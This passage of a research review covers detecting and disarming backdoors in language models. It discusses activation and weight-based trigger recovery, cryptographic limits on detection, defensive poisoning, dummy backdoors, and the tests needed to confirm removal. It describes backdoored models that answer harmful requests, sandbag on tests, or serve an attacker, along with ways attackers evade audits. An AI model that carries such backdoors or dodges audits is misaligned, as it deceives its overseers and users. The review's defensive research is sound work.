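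The table shows the cosine scores for eight of the twelve models tested. The middle columns give the average residual in standard deviations above a group of ordinary prompts. The ranking score is 1 if the groups most relevant to the hidden behaviour come first, and the number in brackets is the average for a random order.

| Hidden behaviour | Prompts with the trigger | Near misses | Ranking score |
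|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 204.3 | 3.7 | 0.78 (0.18) |
| Becomes romantic with distressed users | 7.7 | 0.9 | 0.75 (0.28) |
| Favours redistribution if a federal employee asks about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 | 0.62 (0.31) |
| Repeats a hostile sentence after DEPLOYMENT | 14.9 | 6.1 | 0.40 (0.17) |
| Answers harmful requests between two lines of Shakespeare | 205.1 | 33.2 | 0.48 (0.20) |
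| Answers harmful requests after a secret suffix | 95.1 | 5.9 | 0.80 (0.31) |
| Fails multiple-choice tests without a password | 26.3 | 3.4 | 0.87 (0.17) |
| Censors Chinese political topics (DeepSeek) | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.22 (0.16) |

An auditor doesn't have the triggered prompts, so the large numbers for those prompts are not much use on their own. The ranking score is closer to what an auditor would experience. It was clearly better than chance for all the planted backdoors, but only slightly better for DeepSeek's censorship, which nobody had planted for the experiment.

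The method can also pick out each condition of a two-condition trigger. For the model that favours redistribution, groups about education policy and groups in which the user claims an official legal role both stood out, although neither condition reliably activates the backdoor alone.

Triggers that are arbitrary strings are much harder to recover. For the model with the secret suffix, which comes from the 2024 competition, the highest-ranked groups were requests for help with things like threats, cyberattacks and explosives. These requests suggest that someone has tampered with the model's refusals, but they contain no clue to the suffix. Even the tampering is uncertain, because the reference model started from a Llama 2 model with separate safety training, and two models trained separately for safety will differ somewhat on harmful requests even without tampering.

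The pool of prompts also helped the method somewhat. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without knowing that the models had backdoors, but Haselhorst and colleagues asked it to include a few groups close to the triggers, arguing that any large collection of real prompts would contain them. That is plausible for Harry Potter but less so for a narrow topic. A test on a large collection of real prompts would show how often an auditor would find prompts close to the trigger by chance.

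Haselhorst and colleagues also tried the leaking approach on one of their own backdoored models, and only one of 512 free samples related to the backdoor. About 5% of the fine-tuning examples for their backdoored models contained the trigger, compared with 50% in the Microsoft experiments. If the samples had mirrored the fine-tuning data, about 26 would have contained the trigger. Leaking may therefore become unreliable at poison rates well above those in pretraining attacks. Haselhorst and colleagues report that their method can strengthen the weak evidence from such samples, so an auditor might use both methods.

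An attacker could try to hide the backdoor by training the suspect model to keep its activations close to those of the public model. In a test on the Harry Potter model, this extra training reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100% to less than 50%. The Harry Potter prompts still ranked among the top 31 groups in all but the most heavily trained models. This is encouraging, but Haselhorst and colleagues tested only one backdoor and call the analysis preliminary.

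Every suspect model had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and each audit requires fine-tuning a whole model. The reference model doesn't have to be the suspect's direct ancestor, which could be useful against pretraining poison, where no clean ancestor exists. But the less the two models have in common, the more differences the fine-tuning has to remove before the remaining ones are informative.

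### Reading the trigger from the weights

All of these methods except the embedding comparison run the suspect model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* avoids this by examining how fine-tuning changed the weights. The reasoning is that training a model to respond to a certain token must change the weight matrices that process that token, in a way that affects it more than other tokens.

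Let $\Delta W$ be the difference between one of the suspect model's weight matrices and the same matrix in a trusted fine-tuned model. For each token $k$ in the vocabulary, the method runs the trusted base model to get the vector $x_k$ that represents the token at that matrix's layer. The length of $\Delta W x_k$ measures how much the difference in weights affects that token. The method averages this length over the relevant matrices in a layer to get a score $\sigma(k)$.

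On its own, this score is nearly useless, because fine-tuning a given base model tends to affect the same tokens whatever the data. In two unrelated clean models, the scores had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each token with its own normal range:

$$z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k)-\mu(k)}{s(k)},$$

where $\mu(k)$ and $s(k)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the token's score across comparisons between clean models. Suppose one token scores 20, with a normal mean of 19 and a standard deviation of 2, and another scores 9, with a normal mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The first has the higher raw score, but its $z$ is only 0.5, while the second token's is 10. The method takes each token's highest $z$ across the early layers and reports the top token that consists of at least three letters.

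In one test model, the trigger was the phrase "Quartz ledger:", which made the model agree with a user's wrong answers. The method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. An auditor would still have to find the rest of the phrase, which is a far smaller search than looking for the whole phrase.

The top token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models in the main test. Eight were versions of SmolLM2 with 360 million parameters and six were versions of GPT-2-medium. The 14 models had only six different triggers, because the author trained several models with each trigger, using different random seeds. The author fixed the statistic before inventing these triggers, so the result is less likely to come from tuning the method to the test. Six versions of a 500-million-parameter Qwen model gave the same result, but the author excluded them because that model had learned its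 normal task poorly.

The embeddings did not change in any of these models, so the clue that decided the 2024 competition was not available. The auditor needs the original base model and about six clean fine-tuned versions of it, which the auditor could make by training the base model on an unrelated task. If a backdoor was planted in pretraining, the base model also contains it, so subtracting the base model would remove most of the evidence.

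It is unclear whether the method would work on larger models, since none of the main test models had more than 500 million parameters. The paper cites a different weight-based detector that separated poisoned from clean models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but did only somewhat better than chance at 7 billion. The tests were also narrow in that the poison made up 12.5% of the training prompts and every model had the same payload. An attacker who knows the statistic can train against it and defeat the method without weakening the backdoor.

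The token the method finds is also only a sign of the trigger. When the author restored all the examined weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time, so an auditor can't remove a backdoor just by resetting the weights that revealed it.

### What cryptography rules out

Some backdoors leave no trace that any practical auditor could find. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a classifier can contain a backdoor and still be indistinguishable, to any efficient algorithm, from one trained honestly.

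One proof that testing can't reveal some backdoors uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The attacker adds a signature check to a finished classifier, which then gives the output the attacker wants whenever small details of the input form a valid signature. To find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original, an auditor would have to forge a signature. Seeing some triggered inputs wouldn't help the auditor make new ones. The proof covers only auditors who test the classifier from outside, because one who could read its internal workings might notice the signature check.

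A stronger result covers auditors who have both the weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that trains a classifier on randomly generated features. The attacker uses the prescribed algorithm and clean data but secretly chooses the numbers that are supposed to be random. An auditor who could distinguish these numbers from random ones could also solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer, and later researchers have extended undetectability to some image models and deeper networks.

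These proofs assume that the attacker controls the training process, or at least its random numbers. The theorem therefore matters to anyone who downloads a model from an untrusted supplier, but it doesn't cover attackers who can only post documents on the web. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that backdoors from data poisoning would be detectable.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) makes part of that suspicion precise. Let $V(x)=1$ if input $x$ contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. Suppose the attacker can convey this rule to the model only through a set $S$ of examples labelled according to $V$. Let $h_S(x)=1$ if a model trained on $S$ shows the payload on $x$, and 0 otherwise. If the backdoor works, $h_S$ agrees with $V$ on nearly all inputs, so training has learned the trigger rule from the examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples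 could repeat the process and learn the rule too. The attacker therefore can't use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn from that many examples.

Kaneko tested two trigger rules that depended on a secret key, using models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the results agreed with the proof. When the key was a single position in the input, the attacker could plant the backdoor and the defender could reconstruct the rule. When the rule was cryptographically hard, neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance.

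The proof assumes that the poisoned inputs resemble those on which the backdoor will later be used, and that the defender already has labelled examples containing the trigger. If the trigger is a rare string, a defender with such examples has almost solved the problem already, since one or two triggered prompts might be enough to reveal the string. Kaneko suggests that defenders could get these examples from adversarial testing or from investigating an incident, but an incident means the attacker has already used the backdoor.

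## Disarming triggers that have not been found

A developer who can't find a trigger might still be able to disable it. Training on clean data often removes a backdoor only slowly, and unlearning the backdoor directly requires knowing the trigger. Several groups have therefore planted a second backdoor, whose trigger they know, and then trained the model to ignore that trigger. They hope that the attacker's backdoor will disappear along with their own.

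### Why removing one backdoor might remove another

Training a model to resist one trigger might also disarm triggers that have not been found, if different backdoors share an internal mechanism. For example, a nonsense word and an imitation of Shakespeare look nothing alike, but if both make a model answer harmful requests, both must somehow switch off its tendency to refuse.

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, looked for such an overlap in models with two backdoors that unlock harmful answers. For each trigger $t$, they computed the average change it causes in the model's activations at layer $l$:

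$$\text{TAC}_l(t) = \text{average over prompts } x \text{ of } \big[h_l(x\oplus t) - h_l(x)\big].$$

Here $h_l$ is the activation at the last token, and TAC stands for trigger-activated change. From the middle layers onwards, the changes caused by two triggers of the same kind, such as two writing styles, had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0. For triggers of different kinds, the similarity was 0.6 to 0.8.

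The similarity could arise because two backdoors with the same payload produce similar text. To check this, the researchers compared both triggers with a string found by GCG that unlocks harmful answers without any poisoning. On 16 requests where all three strings led to nearly the same answer, the two planted triggers still resembled each other more than either resembled the GCG string. The sample is small, but the result suggests that backdoors share more than their output.

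### Defensive poisoning

In *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, Kim and Lee (2026) consider a developer who is about to fine-tune a model on instructions that an attacker may have poisoned. The developer replaces 4% of the examples with its own poisoned examples, which contain four two-letter triggers, each paired with a fixed string of unrelated words.

Training on all the data at once partly merges the backdoors. In one model trained this way, the attacker's trigger sometimes produced the developer's strings of words, and the developer's triggers sometimes produced the attacker's payload.

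The developer then breaks the merged backdoor using 128 clean examples, few enough to check by hand. Let $x$ be a clean prompt, $y$ its proper answer, $x_d$ the same prompt with one of the developer's triggers, and $y_d$ that trigger's string of words. Training minimises

$$-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \lambda\log\sigma\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x_d)}{\pi_\theta(y_d\mid x_d)}\right).$$

The first term preserves normal answers, and the second favours the proper answer over the string of words when the trigger is present. Neither stage uses information about the attacker's trigger or payload.

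Kim and Lee tested four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using four kinds of trigger and two payloads, insults and refusals. The attacker had poisoned 20% of the 52,000 training examples. Across the 32 combinations, attack success ranged from 7% to 96% before the defence and was at most 3.7% afterwards. With only fine-tuning on the same 128 clean examples, several attacks still succeeded more than 80% of the time.

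The number of planted triggers mattered a great deal. The table shows attack success rates for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model with the insult payload.

| Developer's triggers | Rare token | Grammatical pattern | Fixed sentence | Paraphrasing style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 7.3% | 43.6% | 95.9% | 94.0% |
| 1 | 0.9% | 99.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
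| 6 | 78.9% | 81.7% | 97.2% | 38.5% |

With six defensive triggers, three of the four attacks worked better than with no defence. Kim and Lee suspect that the model had learned to give a special response to any odd pattern. Each trigger took up another 1% of the data, so the larger amount of defensive poison could also be the cause.

The evidence that the developer's triggers and the attacker's work through the same mechanism is mixed. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama model, both shifted activations partly in the same directions, far more than chance would predict. But when the attacker's trigger was a rare token and the payload was insults, a harmless string that neither side had planted overlapped with the attacker's trigger slightly more than the developer's triggers did. Some of the overlap may therefore reflect how the model processes any strange insertion. For the grammatical pattern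 and the paraphrasing style, the developer's triggers overlapped clearly more than harmless rewording did.

### The dummy backdoor

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues give their dummy backdoor the same payload as the attacker's. If the attacker's backdoor unlocks harmful answers, the developer first fine-tunes the model on 200 harmful requests that contain a made-up word, paired with harmful answers. This round also includes harmful requests without the word, paired with refusals, so that the model doesn't become unsafe in general. The developer then fine-tunes the model on 200 requests that contain the made-up word, this time paired with refusals. The developer can plant the dummy backdoor while training on suspect data or add it to a finished model, in which case the two rounds took less than nine minutes on one graphics processor.

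The unknown triggers were a random string, Shakespearean style and a grammatical pattern. In finished Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, they had worked on 55% to 93% of harmful requests. After the developer removed the dummy, they worked on 0% to 7%. When the Llama model was instead fine-tuned on plain refusals, with no dummy, the three triggers still worked on 58%, 88% and 24% of requests. A helpfulness score out of 10 changed by about 0.2 or less for Llama and Qwen, but fell by 0.4 to 0.6 for Mistral.

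These models also became slightly more likely to refuse harmful requests without a trigger, so a general increase in refusals may account for some of the effect, but not all of it, because the method also worked when the payload was an insult or a wrong answer to a maths problem. In the maths test, the unknown trigger had cut the Llama model's accuracy to 2%, and removing the dummy restored it to 70.5%.

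The method depends on knowing the attacker's payload. When the dummy's payload was an insult and the attacker's was harmful answers, removing the dummy reduced the dummy's success rate to 2% or less, but the attacker's trigger still worked 62% of the time on Llama, 48% on Qwen and 84% on Mistral, compared with roughly 80% to 83% before.

This is hard to reconcile with defensive poisoning, which worked even though its payloads were random words. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) also planted triggers with an unrelated payload, a neutral phrase, and then trained the model to answer normally. On three models with backdoors planted by supervised fine-tuning, average attack success fell from at least 95% to between 3% and 6%. They attribute this to the new backdoors overwriting the old one, so that the attacker's trigger also starts to produce the neutral phrase.

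One possible reason for the difference is that the dummy method plants a single trigger, whereas Lin and colleagues planted two and Kim and Lee usually planted four. Kim and Lee's test with a single trigger failed against the grammatical pattern. But the training procedures also differ in other ways, so a direct comparison would have to vary only the number of triggers.

### Rebuilding the trigger's effect

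A developer can also estimate what an unknown trigger does inside a model and train the model to withstand it, without planting anything. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) did this for image classifiers, but not for language models.

The last layer of such a classifier receives a vector $\hat{x}_i$ for each image, scores each class $k$ using a weight vector $w_k$, and chooses the class with the highest score. For every class, the method finds the shortest vector $s_k$ that makes all the images in a small clean set look like that class:

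$$\min_{s_k}\ \tfrac12\|s_k\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad (w_k-w_j)\cdot(\hat{x}_i+s_k)\ge 0\ \text{ for every image } i \text{ and other class } j.$$

If there are only two classes, the image furthest from class $k$ trails by 6 points, and $w_k-w_j$ has length 2, then the shortest vector has length 6/2 = 3. A small trigger has to be enough to reach the attacker's target class, so backdoor training moves that class closer to the other images, and its vector should be unusually short. In one test with 200 classes, the target's vector was 6.4 standard deviations shorter than average, and the next shortest was 2.5 standard deviations shorter.

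The developer then fine-tunes the model to classify images correctly with and without this vector added. Across six attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, average attack success fell from 99.7% to 2.4%, and accuracy on clean images fell from 93.7% to 92.2%. On traffic signs, attack success fell from 99.0% to 2.4%, and accuracy fell from 94.2% to 93.9%.

With a classifier, the developer doesn't need to know the payload because it can try every class. A language model has no list of classes to try, since its output can be any text. BEEAR, the removal method that damaged some models in Shen and colleagues' tests, is a rough equivalent for language models. It searches for an internal change that makes the model begin its answer with "Sure", then trains the model to stay safe despite that change. BEEAR therefore also assumes a particular payload.

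### What the methods assume and what they cost

| Method | What the developer needs | Must it know the payload? | Tested on poison from pretraining? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive poisoning | Control of instruction tuning and 128 clean examples | No | No |
| Dummy backdoor | The weights, plus examples of the payload and of correct answers | Yes | No |
| Overwriting with two triggers | The weights and some clean training data | No | No |
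| Latent reconstruction | The weights, clean data (5% of the training set in the tests) and a list of possible outputs | No, if it can try every output | No |

How much ability the models seem to lose depends on what they are compared with. After defensive poisoning, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen models answered 77% to 89% of ordinary instructions properly. They had scored 58% to 88% before the defence, so some appeared to improve. But all of them were still below the 90% that the same model scored when trained on unpoisoned data.

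*TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) recommends applying the defence used on a poisoned model to a twin that was never poisoned. In one test on image classifiers, three defences appeared to improve a twin's accuracy by an average of 1.8 points, although it had no backdoor to remove. After the researchers corrected a setting that had left the twin undertrained, the same defences lowered its accuracy by 0.8 points. *Plato's Form* (2026) describes a related check for language models. Its method compares known clean and backdoored models to find components that backdoors have in common, then suppresses them in a suspect model. It caused little loss of ability in clean models.

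### A partial test on pretraining poison

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of these ideas on pretraining poison. The researchers studied six models, each with up to eight backdoors that switched the text's language, mood or capitalisation, or produced a fixed sentence. They trained each model to ignore one trigger, then tested the others.

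In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the backdoor for German or for either kind of capitalisation also suppressed the one for French. The same amount of training without triggers had no such effect. But the fixed sentences still worked as triggers almost every time after the researchers removed other kinds of backdoors. This is a bad sign for agents, because an exact command is more like a fixed sentence than a change of mood.

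Two of the models, both from the Gaperon family, already had French and German backdoors from pretraining. In the larger one, removing a lower-case backdoor that the researchers had added later also weakened the French and German ones. A developer with poisoned pretraining data would want this effect, but it was only partial. All the main triggers were sequences of three rare words, so the models may have learned to ignore strings of that form.

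### Ten passwords or one master password

Forethought proposes two versions of this strategy for backdoors that make a very capable model serve an attacker. Neither appears to have a published test. In the first, the developer waits until the attacker can no longer change the model, trains in ten passwords of its own, and then trains them all out, hoping that this also removes the attacker's password. In the second, the developer trains in ten passwords that trigger bad behaviour and a master password that overrides them. It then includes the master password in the model's context whenever the model is in use, hoping that it also overrides the attacker's password.

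To test the ten-password idea, one team could plant a secret loyalty in a model without telling a second team the password or the payload. After the second team had trained its own passwords into the model and then out again, the first team would try the original password. The number of passwords and the total amount of password training should vary separately, given how badly six triggers performed for Kim and Lee. Some runs should include a password that triggers the attacker's payload, and others should not. If the backdoor was removed only in runs that included that payload, the developer would still have to guess the payload. A control model given the same amount of ordinary training would show how much of the backdoor disappears without password training.

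To test the master password, the team would leave some passwords out of the override training and check whether the master password blocked them too. They would then try the attacker's password with and without the master password, including in long conversations where the two are far apart. Forethought imagines an insider adding the attacker's password to a system prompt, and that insider might also be able to delete the master password.

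The closest method is probably PDB (Wei and colleagues, 2024), which plants a defensive trigger in an image classifier and adds that trigger to every input. Lin and colleagues tested a version of PDB on language models, and it left average attack success rates of 18% to 40%. However, they describe only planting the defensive backdoors, not adding the trigger to inputs, so they may not have tested a trigger that stays in the context.

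A master password would leave the attacker's backdoor in the weights, which could help developers detect triggers. A developer could run a suspicious prompt with and without the master password, and a large difference between the answers would suggest that the prompt contains a trigger.

### Whether the backdoor is really gone

A developer who never finds the trigger can't directly test whether the backdoor is gone, and the available evidence can mislead. In the failed test with an insulting dummy, a developer checking only the dummy would have seen it stop working and might have declared success. On the Qwen model, compliance with harmful requests that had no trigger also fell, from 18% to 5%, so ordinary safety tests would have been reassuring too.

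Developers can test a removal method by planting extra backdoors and leaving some of them out of the removal training. If 20 held-out backdoors all stopped working, the developer could be 95% confident that the method fails on fewer than about 14% of similar backdoors. But an attacker may choose a very different kind. Bouger and colleagues warn that attackers could design backdoors that this sort of training doesn't disable. Iwahana and colleagues did not test their dummy method against an attacker who knew about it.

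Recovering a trigger doesn't prove that a model is safe either, because there may be others. In one test, removing a single dummy reduced three unknown backdoors with the same payload to 4% or less. A developer who had recovered one of those triggers might have stopped there. After disarming a model, a developer can also keep searching for the trigger in a copy of the original weights and test anything it finds on the repaired model.

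Removal training might also hide a backdoor instead of removing it. In *Sleeper Agents*, adversarial training made models better at recognising their real trigger, so they looked safer although the backdoor remained. In the successful experiments here, the researchers tested the attacker's actual trigger and found that it rarely worked, so the training had not just hidden the backdoor.

Disarming a model may leave the backdoor dormant rather than remove it. To test this, researchers could fine-tune a repaired model and a never-poisoned one on a few triggered examples and see whether the payload returns faster in the repaired model. Lai and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can amplify a nearly dormant backdoor, so a developer that disarms a model before reinforcement learning may need to do it again afterwards.
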